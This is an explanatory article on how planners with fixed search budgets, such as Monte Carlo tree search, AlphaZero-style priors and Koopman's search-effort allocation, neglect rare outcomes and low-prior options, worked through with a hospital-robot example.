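# Limited search budgets and the neglect of low-probability paths in planning algorithms

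## Planners, search budgets and two kinds of low probability

A planner is a program that chooses actions by working out where sequences of actions could lead. Chess engines contain planners, as do many robots that navigate warehouses and hospitals on their own. Almost no planner can examine every possible future before it has to act, so it works within a search budget, a fixed amount of computation for each decision. Most planners use this budget on futures that look likely and rewarding. This usually works well, but it can leave unexamined a future that looks unlikely and unrewarding but turns out to matter.

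Most of the vocabulary comes from a standard framework, the Markov decision process. *Planning Under Uncertainty* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks) defines a state as a description of the system at one moment that captures everything relevant to the decision. An action changes the state, and when its effect is uncertain, the planner's model assigns each possible outcome a probability. A path is one possible sequence of actions and outcomes from the present state. A reward is a number that scores a single step, and a policy is a rule that picks an action from what the planner has observed so far. A policy's expected value is the average total reward of all the paths that could follow from it, weighted by their probabilities. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

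### A robot with two routes

Suppose a hospital robot has to carry a parcel from the loading dock to a ward. The corridor route takes 4 minutes, and the courtyard route, which is always open, takes 6. On one trip in fifty, a bed blocks the corridor's fire door three minutes in, and the robot has to turn back and go through the courtyard, for a total of 12 minutes. The state is the robot's position and what it has seen of the door. The actions are the two routes, and each minute of travel carries a reward of minus one.

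The policy "always try the corridor first" has an expected travel time of 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 12, or 4.16 minutes, which is well under 6. A planner that left out the bed would estimate 4 minutes and pick the same route, so the omission wouldn't make the trip any longer.

If the parcel is instead blood for an operation, and a late arrival does as much harm as 200 minutes of travel, the corridor's expected cost rises to 7.92 and the courtyard becomes the better choice. (The courtyard is better whenever a late arrival counts for more than 104 minutes.) A planner that leaves out the bed still calculates a cost of 4 for the corridor and sends the robot that way. The probability of a blocked door is the same as before, but the stakes (the size of the loss if a case arises and the planner has not prepared for it) are higher.

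*SPARROW* (Sahak, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a very similar problem in robotics. It presents a planner for robots that travel on fixed networks of routes, where a person, a cart or a piece of furniture may temporarily block the way. The robot can wait, spend time identifying the obstacle, or take another route. On a physical robot, the planner cut the mean time to reach the goal by 20.5% compared with the earlier *OSCAR* (2026), which learns how long different classes of obstacle tend to stay and limits waiting time. The main design difference is that *SPARROW* also simulates blockages the robot might meet after changing route.

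### Why planners economise, and how

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, gives the number of possible action sequences as the number of options at each step raised to the power of the number of steps. With ten options and eight steps, there are 100 million sequences. If chance gives each action two possible outcomes, there are 25.6 billion paths. A computer that checks a million paths a second would take under two minutes to check 100 million and about seven hours to check 25.6 billion. Adding a ninth step would increase the seven hours to about six days.

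A planner can save computation by searching only to a fixed depth, taking the first action, and planning again from the state it reaches. The textbook chapter *Online Planning* illustrates the risk of not looking far enough ahead with a system that tells an aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. If the system looks only 10 seconds ahead, its warnings come too late to be safe. Looking 20 seconds ahead works better but still misses some cases where an earlier warning would help, and looking more than 40 seconds ahead brings no further improvement.

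Planners can also prune, which means removing a branch from the search so that nothing below it is examined. Some pruning is certain to give the same answer as a full search. Branch and bound, for example, drops an option only when the best it could deliver is worse than what another option is sure to deliver. On a standard test problem, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, branch and bound visited about a third as many states as the full search. But the saving depends on having tight bounds, and in the worst case there is none. Planners therefore also prune branches that only look unpromising, with no guarantee of reaching the same answer as a full search. People do this too. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which the best route passed through large losses before later gains. The participants explored several branches but cut off those that looked unpromising.

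The planner can also sample a few outcomes for each action instead of listing them all. The computation required then stops growing with the number of possible states, although it still multiplies with every extra step of lookahead.

### Rollouts and Monte Carlo tree search

A rollout is one simulated run from a state onward. The program chooses actions by a simple rule, draws outcomes at random from its model, and adds up the rewards. The average over many rollouts estimates the starting state's value. If the hospital robot's planner runs twenty rollouts down the corridor, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them includes the bed. The average is then exactly 4 minutes, and the results give no sign that an outcome is missing.

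Monte Carlo tree search uses rollouts more selectively. It keeps a tree of the positions it has reached, with a running average score for each option. Each simulation walks down the tree, adds a new position when it reaches the edge, estimates that position's value (often with a rollout), and updates the averages on the way back up. At each position, the search favors options with a high average and gives a bonus to those with few visits, where a visit is one pass through a position. The tree therefore grows unevenly. According to *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022), more effort goes to the parts that have looked promising so far. The search continues until its budget runs out, which may be a number of iterations or an amount of time, according to *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method.

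*Online Planning* follows the first few steps of such a search on 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles left, right, up or down. One trial of each move scores 72 for left, 44 for down, 36 for right and 88 for up. The next simulation tries up again, draws a different position and scores 44, so up's average falls to 66 and left takes the lead. Down and right have each had only one poor rollout, and whether they get enough trials for a fair estimate depends on how much budget remains.

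Stronger systems add a learned guide to the search. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, has a neural network that outputs a prior for each move, which rates how promising the move looks before any search, and a value estimate for the position. Murphy explains that the priors control the breadth of the search and the value estimates control its depth, since the program can stop at a position and use the estimate instead of playing on. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) credits the priors with keeping the search away from legal but weak moves, and likens this to how professional players choose which lines to calculate.

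### Rare outcomes and unpromising options

"Low probability" can therefore mean two different things. A low-probability outcome is an event that rarely happens, according to the planner's model, such as the bed blocking the fire door. A low-prior option is an action that the planner's guide rates as unlikely to be worth examining. Suppose the robot learned its guide from months of trips on which the corridor was nearly always faster, and the guide now gives the courtyard a rating of 1%. The rating reflects only how rarely the courtyard was faster on those trips. The courtyard is open every day, and the robot could take it on any trip.

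One example is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, whose guide learns to predict which moves the search will visit most. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move appeared in the network's middle layers but ranked below another move in its final output. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network favoured a quiet move in 68.3%. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the engine's own value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the guide's top choice. Evaluating both positions would therefore usually have been enough to identify the better move, but a low prior makes the search less likely to evaluate the winning one. These results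 are for the guide alone, and a search with a large enough budget can still reach the move.

The distinction matters most when there is an opponent. The bed blocks the corridor on one trip in fifty whatever the planner does, but a chess player who discovers a strong reply that the engine's guide rates at one in a thousand can play it in every game. The low rating offers no protection because it is closer to a measure of how often the program itself would play the move, and doesn't measure how often an opponent will. In self-play, as Murphy describes it, the program models its opponent with its own policy, with the roles reversed. Murphy adds that agents trained this way are vulnerable to deliberate attack, and that humans have beaten superhuman Go programs with such attacks.

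The Canadian Traveller Problem is a version of the robot's problem that suits this harsher setting. Up to a fixed number of roads on a map are closed, and the traveller discovers each closure only on reaching one end of the road. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (2026) uses the usual measure, which ignores probabilities and divides the distance travelled by the distance that would have been enough with full knowledge of the closures. Applied to the robot's travel times, the worst-case ratio is 12 divided by 6, or 2, for the corridor and 6 divided by 4, or 1.5, for the courtyard. The courtyard therefore does better on this measure, although the corridor was almost two minutes faster on average.

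### Why a case goes unhandled

A planner may fail on a case that its model contains because the search never reached that case. The simulator could have produced the bed, but no rollout included it, or pruning removed the branch first. A larger search budget fixes this, and allocating the same budget better may fix it too.

More search doesn't help with cases the model leaves out. The simulator that Sahak and colleagues built places new obstacles on every route with equal probability and doesn't learn a separate rate for each route. This is a reasonable simplification, but if beds often block one fire door, more searching won't reveal in advance that this door is worse than the others. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) study a more difficult case, in which the decision maker doesn't know that certain actions exist. They are less concerned about unknown states, since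 known actions can lead to those. To handle unknown actions, they add an "explore" action that has some chance of revealing a new one. That chance may rise with each failure, as when someone looking for a phone's power button has fewer places left to try. It may also fall, as when a mathematician looking for a proof begins to doubt that one exists. If the chance is too low, the decision maker can never learn to act near-optimally, even if it knows that exactly one action remains to be found and what reward that action would bring.

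A planner can also examine a path and misjudge it. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check every position against its true value. In many positions the program's policy picked the winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss. Sahak and colleagues find a plainer error in *OSCAR*, which considers other routes but overestimates their cost because it assumes that the robot will wait out any further blockage, when it could change route again. Rollouts, which backgammon players use to compare moves, can go wrong in the same way. A program that plays some type of position badly will undervalue every move that leads there, however many games it plays out.

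These failures look alike from outside because in each one the planner was unprepared for something that happened. Rerunning the planner with a much larger search budget is a useful but imperfect test. If the failure persists, it is less likely that the planner skipped the case. If the failure disappears, the planner may have skipped the case, or it may have misjudged it at first and corrected the estimate by searching deeper.

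### Patches and displacement

The obvious response to a newly found unhandled case is a patch, a change that deals with that one case. If the robot's planner runs 1,000 rollouts per decision and its engineers reserve 100 for the blocked fire door, only 900 remain for everything else. This loss is called displacement, and it occurs when a new case takes a share of a fixed budget, leaving less search or training effort for existing cases. Adding a missing action to the model has a similar effect. An eleventh option at every step increases the eight-step planner's action sequences from 100 million to 214 million, so the same budget covers less than half the fraction it did before.

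Displacement need not do any harm. If most of the 1,000 rollouts were repeating the same four-minute trip, losing a hundred of them will hardly affect the planner's results. Some safeguards also work outside the search. The robot in the experiments by Sahak and colleagues stops short of any obstacle it detects and returns control to the planner, so the search uses none of its budget on collisions.

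Whether a planner can safely neglect an unlikely path depends on how much is lost if that path occurs. Leaving the bed out of the calculation was harmless when a blocked door added eight minutes, but it was a serious mistake when a blocked door added 200. A planner with a fixed budget has to make this judgement about many paths at once, usually before it has examined them, and any effort it puts into one leaves less for the others.

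## How an ideal planner would divide a fixed budget

The mathematics of dividing a limited search effort grew out of submarine hunting. During the Second World War, a US Navy research group needed an efficient way to detect hostile submarines, according to Hong's *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023). The mathematician Bernard Koopman wrote up the navy's results in 1946, published a paper on the division of effort in 1953, and finished a fuller account with the third part of *The Theory of Search* (1957). A patrol has limited hours to divide among the areas where a submarine may be. A planner similarly has a fixed search budget to divide among the cases it must prepare for.

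### Koopman's rule

Koopman first needed to know how the chance of finding a target grows with effort. Engler (1970) gives the derivation in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*. A searcher follows a wandering track of length L through a region of area A and detects things within a strip of effective width W. If the track is divided into N short pieces, each has a chance of about WL/(NA) of finding the target, so the chance that they all miss is (1 − WL/(NA))^N. As N grows, this approaches e^(−x), where x = WL/A is the area swept divided by the area of the region. The chance of success is therefore 1 − e^(−x). Sweeping an area as large as the whole region (x = 1) finds the target only 63% of the time, because a wandering track keeps crossing itself. Doubling the effort raises this to 86%.

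Rollouts follow nearly the same curve. For the hospital robot's twenty rollouts, x is 20/50, or 0.4, so the chance of missing the bed is e^(−0.4), or about two in three, as before.

Now give each case i a weight w_i, which is its probability multiplied by its stakes, and let x_i be the effort the planner spends on it. If that effort prevents a fraction 1 − e^(−x_i) of the expected loss, the ideal planner chooses its efforts to maximise

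Σ w_i(1 − e^(−x_i)), with Σ x_i = B and every x_i ≥ 0,

where B is the search budget. A little more effort on case i prevents further loss at the rate w_i e^(−x_i), which starts at w_i and falls as effort builds up. If two cases were both receiving effort and had different rates, the planner could do better by moving effort from the lower to the higher. At the best division, then, all the cases that receive effort share a single rate, λ. Setting w_i e^(−x_i) = λ gives x_i = ln(w_i/λ). For a case whose weight is below λ this would be negative, which means that even the first scrap of effort there would prevent less loss than it does elsewhere. The full rule is

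x_i = max(0, ln(w_i/λ)).

The budget B determines λ. The planner starts with λ at the largest weight, where no case receives effort, and lowers it until the efforts add up to B. Each case starts to receive effort as λ drops below its weight. If K cases receive effort, then ln λ is the sum of the logarithms of their weights, minus B, all divided by K. The general version of this procedure, which Hong takes from Lawrence Stone's 1975 book on search theory, covers any search in which returns start at a finite rate and then steadily diminish.

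A case whose weight is below λ gets none of the budget, because the benefit from effort starts at a finite rate. If the benefit grew with the square root of effort instead, the starting rate would be infinite, and every case would get a share proportional to the square of its weight. The exponential curve is itself an assumption, which De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought fairly realistic for many military searches but not for some others. He extended the theory beyond it. Engler gives oil exploration as an example of where the curve fails. The theory also usually assumes that a searcher can divide effort as finely as it likes, as INFORMS (2017) notes in a history of the field, whereas rollouts come in whole numbers.

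Some cases are harder to examine than others. In Hong's two-area version, the probability of detection after effort x is 1 − e^(−rx), where the rate r differs between areas. The first small amount of effort in an area returns rw per unit, where w is the area's weight, so a case that takes twice as long to examine needs twice the weight to qualify. If a planner examines the bed only when a rollout produces it, r is also one in fifty. The bed's rarity then reduces both its weight and the rate at which rollouts find it, unless the planner simulates rare events more often than they happen.

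### A worked example

Suppose the robot's planner has a budget of 3 and knows of four cases: a crowded lift, a blocked fire door, glare that blinds a sensor, and a fire alarm. Later, its engineers discover that one ward door locks itself at night. The table shows the ideal division before and after the planner adds this case. "Loss" is the expected loss remaining after the effort, and stakes are in arbitrary units.

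| Case | Weight (probability × stakes) | Effort before | Effort after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded lift | 0.60 (0.3 × 2) | 1.83 | 1.58 | 0.096 | 0.123 |
| Blocked fire door | 0.25 (0.02 × 12.5) | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.096 | 0.123 |
| Sensor glare | 0.12 (0.01 × 12) | 0.22 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| Fire alarm | 0.03 (0.0001 × 300) | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Locked ward door (new) | 0.25 (0.005 × 50) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.250 | 0.123 |
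| Total | | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.569 | 0.519 |

To find the "before" column, we can assume that only the three cases with the largest weights receive effort. Then ln λ = (ln 0.60 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.12 − 3)/3 = −2.34, and λ = 0.096. The fire alarm's weight of 0.03 is below λ, so the assumption holds. The efforts are ln(0.60/0.096) = 1.83, ln(0.25/0.096) = 0.95 and ln(0.12/0.096) = 0.22. The remaining loss is λ for each of these three cases and 0.03 for the alarm, for a total of 0.319 on the four old cases. The alarm would receive effort only if the budget rose above 6.5.

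Ignoring the ward door adds 0.25 to the total loss, which becomes 0.569. If the planner includes the door, λ becomes (0.60 × 0.25 × 0.25 × e^(−3))^(1/3), or 0.123, and the glare case, at 0.12, falls just below λ and no longer receives any effort. The ward door takes 0.71 units of effort, all of it from cases that the planner was already working on. The total loss falls to 0.519, so including the door is worthwhile. But displacement raises the loss on the four old cases from 0.319 to 0.396, or by about a quarter. An engineer who tested the planner only on those cases would see it get worse, even though it had made the best possible use of its budget.

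This happens only if the new case's weight is above the original λ. If the ward door's weight had been 0.09, which is below that λ, the ideal planner would have spent nothing on it even after learning that it existed.

Adding about 0.95 units to the budget would undo the damage. That is ln(0.25/0.096), the effort needed to bring the ward door down to the old λ while the other cases keep what they had. The extra budget can come later. Koopman showed, as Engler recounts, that when a search fails and the searcher gets more effort to divide, the best division gives every area the total it would have had under one larger budget.

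### When a new case displaces nothing

The example depends on a hard cap. Suppose instead that the planner has no limit on computation and works on each case until the return falls to 0.096 per unit of effort. The effort on each case then depends only on that case's own weight. The ward door gets 0.95 units, the old cases keep theirs, and the planner takes longer. An aircraft's control computer that runs to a fixed schedule can't take that extra time. A generous cap isn't quite the same as spare budget either, since adding the ward door with B = 10 still raises the loss on the old cases from 0.050 to 0.091.

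Some planners save part of their budget by stopping early. The game-playing program in *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) stops searching when further simulations look too unlikely to change its move, and carries the unused simulations over to the next move.

A repair may also cover several cases at once. If working out how to get past a blocked fire door also tells the robot how to get past a locked ward door, the 0.95 units it already spends on the first will cut the loss on the second from 0.25 to 0.096, with no change to any other case. The total is then 0.416, well below the 0.519 that the planner achieved by treating the doors separately. (It could reach 0.394 by moving some effort from the glare and the lift to the shared repair, at a small cost to the old cases.)

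The planner can also work out a repair once and store it. If it computes a detour around the ward door in advance, each later decision needs only a lookup. People seem to do something similar. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues cite evidence in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* that people store and reuse sequences of actions. Stored repairs work best when the situation is easy to recognise and the right response stays the same. If the detour depends on where the robot is and what it is carrying, the planner has to compute it afresh, which uses part of the search budget again.

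### What a computation is worth

Under Koopman's rule, all preparation is useful, but when a planner must choose between actions, a computation helps only if it might change the choice. Hay and colleagues trace this idea to the 1960s, when James Matheson applied decision theory to the choice of what to compute and I. J. Good independently proposed controlling chess search the same way. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a working method in the 1980s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the definition they used: the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the computations involved.

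Suppose one parcel in ten is blood for an operation, and the robot can read the label before it leaves. The corridor takes 4.16 minutes on average for ordinary parcels, but counts as 7.92 minutes for blood. Without reading labels, the robot should always take the corridor, because its average of 4.54 minutes across all parcels is less than the courtyard's 6. If the robot reads the label, it can take the courtyard for blood and save the equivalent of 1.92 minutes on one trip in ten, or 0.19 minutes per trip on average. Reading the label is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about 11 seconds. By contrast, a simulation that could only move the courtyard's estimate to somewhere between 5.5 and 6.5 minutes has no value for ordinary parcels, because the corridor would still be faster.

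Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, expresses the expected benefit of a computation as an integral. If the best move so far has value m, and p(x) is the probability density of another move's estimated value after the computation, the expected benefit is the integral of (x − m)p(x) over values of x above m. Outcomes below m add nothing. A position is irrelevant if no change in its value could alter which move looks best, so the program can prune it without affecting the choice. The program repeatedly runs the remaining computation with the highest net value, and it moves when no computation has a positive net value.

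Russell tested the method on the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips branches only when they provably can't affect the result. When alpha-beta searched six moves ahead, his program won six games out of eight while examining about 76,000 positions, compared with alpha-beta's 4.6 million. Eight games are weak evidence of which program plays better, but the sixtyfold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

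### Why looking one computation ahead is not enough

The full definition requires the planner to consider everything it might compute afterwards, which is usually impractical. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, therefore valued each computation as if it were the last one before the move. They showed that this single-step assumption does not hold in general, but their Othello program still beat alpha-beta comfortably.

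A planner that looks only one step ahead can stop searching too early. Suppose option A is known to succeed 70% of the time. The planner has no data on option B, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and starts with an estimate of 50%. One successful trial would raise the estimate to 67%, and one failure would lower it to 33%. A still looks better either way, so a single trial has no value and the planner stops at once. But the first two trials have a one-in-three chance of both succeeding, which would raise B's estimate to 75%, and switching would then gain 5 percentage points. If each trial reduces the payoff by half a point, a planner that tries B up to twice, stopping if the first trial fails, gains 1.67 points on average from switching and loses 0.75 to the trials.

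In a game tree, the gap can be much longer. An attack that begins with a sacrifice may look worse for several moves before it looks better, and none of the early steps can change the choice by itself. A planner that values each step separately will neglect the branch even with plenty of budget left.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it recommends another computation, the optimal rule does too. Their remedy, the blinkered policy, considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same option. In simulated choices among 25 options, it clearly beat every other rule they tried, while the one-step rule soon stopped improving because no single trial could change its choice.

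They also criticise the rule that usually directs Monte Carlo tree search, which was designed for bandit problems. In those problems, named after slot machines, every trial of a poor option costs real money. Simulating a poor move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the rule gives too few simulations to moves whose current estimates are low. A planner most needs to recheck those moves if its early estimates are unreliable. On a small Go board, a program that used the value of information to choose which first move to simulate won up to 64% of its games against the standard method. Some of that advantage came from saving unused simulations rather than from choosing better moves to simulate.

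A new option can also change which existing options are worth checking. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, another is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and the planner can use some of its budget to learn either value. With only these two available, checking the first improves the choice by 0.25 on average. Checking only the second improves nothing, because the planner would choose that option whatever it learned. If a third option with a known value of 1 is added, checking the second becomes more useful than checking the first, improving the choice by 0.375 on average. The third option redirects the search without using any budget, whereas displacement in Koopman's sense requires a new case to use up effort.

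Choosing computations perfectly is hard, sometimes harder than the original search, although a quick approximation can still help (Shperberg, *Meta-level Techniques for Planning, Search, and Scheduling*, 2021). One of Shperberg's methods addresses the one-step problem directly by valuing rollouts in batches. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent work uses greedy or approximate solutions, or is limited to small problems.

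People also tend to stop too soon. Callaway and colleagues asked participants to choose a route through locations with hidden gains and losses, each of which they could reveal for a fee. The participants earned about 70% of what an optimal planner would have. When they departed from the optimal strategy, they stopped too early 28.3% of the time and too late only 6.3% of the time. In the remaining cases, they revealed a different location from the one the optimal planner would have chosen.

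### Options that get no attention

Economists have reached a similar cut-off from different assumptions. In the theory of rational inattention, a decision maker can learn as much as it likes about its options, but learning lowers its utility by an amount that depends on how closely its choices track the truth. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, show that the best strategy typically leaves some options unconsidered, meaning that the decision maker never chooses them and learns nothing about them. The remaining options form what marketing researchers call a consideration set.

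In their simplest example, exactly one of ten goods is of high quality, and each good is 80% as likely as the one before it to be that one. At one price of information, the buyer considers only the first three. There is a 45% chance that the good one is among the other seven, but the buyer ignores them because none is likely enough on its own. The buyer also makes mistakes among the three it considers, and whichever of them it picks is the good one only about 31% of the time. As information gets cheaper, the buyer considers more goods and makes fewer mistakes.

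But cheaper information doesn't always widen the set of options the buyer considers. In another example, the buyer can take a safe option worth 5.5 or one of five risky options, each equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. When information is very expensive, the buyer takes the safe option without looking at the others. At a much lower price, it considers only the risky options, because at least one is good 31 times out of 32 and it can usually find one. The safe option would be better when all five are worthless, but recognising that case costs more than it saves. The safe option returns as a fallback only when information becomes cheaper still. Under Koopman's rule, by contrast, a larger budget never removes a case from the search.

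Caplin and colleagues also give a test for whether a new option will get any attention, which compares its payoff in each state of the world with what the existing choices already deliver there and averages over the states. An option that does well where the existing choices do badly can pass even if it is mediocre overall. In the journal version, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) add that in such richer settings one can identify the consideration set only as a whole, not by ranking options one by one.

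### When the weights are unknown

The main objection to this approach is that it assumes the weights are known. A planner rarely knows how likely each case is or how much it would lose in that case, and it may not have a complete list of cases.

Hong extends this criticism to search theory itself. Suppose a searcher assigns a 90% chance to one area and 10% to another that is equally searchable. Koopman's rule puts nothing into the second area until the budget exceeds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so a smaller search cannot find a target there. Hong proves that, under mild conditions, some other set of beliefs would have given a better actual chance of success. This is a limited objection, because choosing those beliefs would require knowing where the target is. A more serious problem is a location missing from the searcher's list, which gets no effort at any budget. Hong's example is the search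 for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, where wrong information led to an initial model that left out the aircraft's true location.

Moderate errors about listed cases matter less, because effort depends on the logarithm of the weight. In the robot's original four-case problem, if the blocked fire door has twice the weight the planner assumed, the error adds only 0.021 to the total loss. If the fire alarm has twice its assumed weight, the error adds nothing, because 0.06 is still below the cut-off. Errors do more harm when they leave an important case below the cut-off. If the alarm's stakes are ten times what the planner assumed, its true weight is 0.30, and giving it no effort adds 0.077 to the loss.

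One reply is to track how uncertain each estimate is. *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues, 2024) describes a search with two actions, one rated 15 and the other 20. Ordinary tree search keeps returning to the second. If the first rating could be wrong by 10 and the second only by 2, the search should explore the first much more than it does. On maze problems, a search that used accurate uncertainty estimates did much better than ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. When the researchers used two popular methods to learn the uncertainties, the estimates weren't accurate enough to improve planning. The results support both the theory and the objection to it, because the gain depended on accurate uncertainty estimates, which a real planner may not have.

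Another reply is to reserve some effort for cases that are not on the list. If the robot's planner sets aside a tenth of its budget, or 0.3 units, the loss on its four known cases rises from 0.319 to 0.350. Spending the whole reserve on a single unlisted case offsets this increase if that case has a weight of about 0.12 or more. If the planner has to spread the reserve evenly over ten suspected cases of equal weight, their combined weight must exceed 1.03, which is more than that of the four known cases. A reserve is therefore much easier to justify when the planner has some idea where to look. It also requires a guess about the weight of the unlisted cases, so this reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

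When an opponent picks the case, the planner can ignore the probabilities and minimise the largest loss the opponent could still inflict. The solution has the same form as Koopman's rule, with stakes in place of weights. For the robot's four original cases, it puts all 3 units into the fire alarm, which has by far the highest stakes and previously received nothing. This plan would be reasonable against an adversary who can trigger the alarm at will, but poor for a hospital, where no one chooses which case the robot faces. The method still requires a list of cases and their stakes, so a planner facing an opponent also needs a reserve.

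## What sampling and tree search can be proved to miss

Koopman's rule divides effort among cases the planner has already listed. Most planners have no such list and discover cases as they search. To save effort, they drop some outcomes, sample others, and use a heuristic to guide the search through the rest. Each of these shortcuts has calculable limits.

### Dropping unlikely outcomes

Suppose a planner drops outcomes with a total probability of ε at one decision and treats the rest as the only possibilities. Let K be the average value of the outcomes it keeps and D the average value of those it drops. The true value is (1 − ε)K + εD, but the planner calculates K, so its error is ε(D − K). If all the values lie within a range of width R, the error is at most εR.

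For the hospital robot's blocked door, ε is 0.02, so the error is 0.16 minutes when the robot carries an ordinary parcel (R = 8) and 3.92 minutes when it carries blood (R = 196). Only the error for blood exceeds the corridor's apparent lead of 2 minutes.

The bound holds in both cases, but it provides no reassurance in the second. To keep the error within 2 minutes, the planner can drop outcomes with a total probability of at most 2/R. That limit is 25% when R is 8 and about 1% when R is 196. If one outcome is a death that the hospital counts as ten million minutes, the limit falls to one in five million. Few models are accurate enough to show that an outcome is that rare.

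Small omissions also add up. If the planner drops outcomes with a total probability of 1% at every step, the chance of meeting a dropped outcome within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A planner that replans after each step can recover from many of these outcomes, but it can't undo losses that have already happened.

### Events that no rollout produces

A planner that samples can miss outcomes by chance rather than by design. An event with probability 0.001 has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 rollouts, since 0.999^500 is 0.61. For a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once, the planner needs about 3/p rollouts, or 3,000 in this case. By the same arithmetic, 500 rollouts without an accident establish with 95% confidence only that the accident's probability is below 3/500, or 0.6%. If the accident is equivalent to a 10,000-minute delay, it could still add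 up to 60 minutes to the expected delay of each trip.

Even a single appearance in 500 rollouts gives an estimated probability of 0.002, twice the true figure. A planner with this budget therefore misses the event in 61% of its decisions and overestimates its probability at least twofold in the other 39%. Estimating the probability to within about 10% takes around 100/p rollouts, or 100,000.

A single extreme value can also mislead a search that relies on averages. Asai and Wissow (2026), in *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning*, give the example of a branch whose estimated costs are 3, 5, 4 and infinity, where infinity marks a dead end. The average is infinite, so the search would abandon the branch even though it may contain a solution. Some planners leave dead ends out of the average, which Asai and Wissow say has no statistical justification. This does little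 harm in their problems, where each action has only one possible result and the planner can steer around a dead end. If chance could lead to the dead end, the average would omit an outcome the planner needs to consider.

Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* summarises a guarantee for sampling, proved by Michael Kearns and colleagues for problems in which later rewards count for less. A tree whose size does not depend on the number of states is enough to find a nearly optimal action. The tree can safely leave out rare states because the result assumes bounded rewards, just as the cutoff bound needs a finite R. But the tree is enormous. With two actions, rewards that lose 10% of their weight per step and a permitted error of 0.1, the formulas give about 46 levels with 200 samples per action, ignoring constant factors, or about 10^120 positions.

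*Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues, 2021) compares two planners for problems in which the true state is hidden. POMCP has to visit every possible observation at least once. DESPOT builds its tree from a sampled subset, which reduces computation but leaves out whatever the sample missed.

### Estimating the probability of the unseen

A planner can estimate the total probability of the cases it has not yet seen without knowing what they are. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of cases seen exactly once divided by the number of samples.

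Suppose the robot's planner simulates 500 trips. Nothing happens on 470, the lift is crowded on 13, and a bed blocks the fire door on 11. Each of the other six trips has a problem that appears only once, such as a spilled drink or a ladder. The estimate is 6/500, so about 1.2% of further trips should bring something new. This works because any of the 500 trips could equally well have come last, and the last trip would have been new only if its case appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of six trips.

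The estimate works best when there are many different rare cases. If there were 200 possible problems, each with probability 0.001, about 121 of them would still be unseen after 500 trips. Together they would have a probability of about 12%, and the estimate would usually be close to that. But if there is only one such problem and it hasn't occurred on any trip, the count doesn't include it, and the estimate may be zero.

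Even a good estimate measures only the probability of the missing outcomes, not their severity, so the missing 1.2% might be spilled drinks or fires. The estimate also excludes anything the simulator can't produce, so it helps with cases the planner has examined too little but not with cases missing from its model. Finally, it assumes independent samples, whereas tree search uses the results of earlier simulations to guide later ones.

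### How tree search chooses where to look

The standard rule for Monte Carlo tree search is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006. At each position, the search follows the option a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c√(ln N / n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations through option a, n(a) is the number of visits to a, and N is the total number of visits to the position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the option receives visits, because an average of more results is more reliable, and grows slowly while the search visits other options. An option with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every option at a position once before it repeats any.

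That is expensive in a game like Go, which has 362 possible actions on a full-size board. AlphaZero's rule therefore adds the learned prior P(a):

score(a) = Q(a) + cP(a)√N / (1 + n(a))

The bonus is now proportional to the prior, and the 1 in the denominator keeps it finite for an untried move. A search can therefore spend its whole budget without ever trying a particular move. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, notes that the designers appear to have found this formula by experiment and that a theoretical justification came later.

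The rule gives a rough figure for how long an untried move must wait. Its score is its starting value plus cP√N. The leading move has received nearly all the visits, so its own bonus is close to zero. If the leader's average exceeds the untried move's starting value by Δ, the search first tries the move when cP√N is greater than Δ, or when

N > (Δ/(cP))²

With a gap of 0.1, c = 1.5 and a prior of 0.0001, this is about 440,000 visits. (AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, assigned a probability of about one in 10,000 to the move that turned its fourth game against Lee Sedol in 2016.) Because the formula squares the prior, a prior ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many visits.

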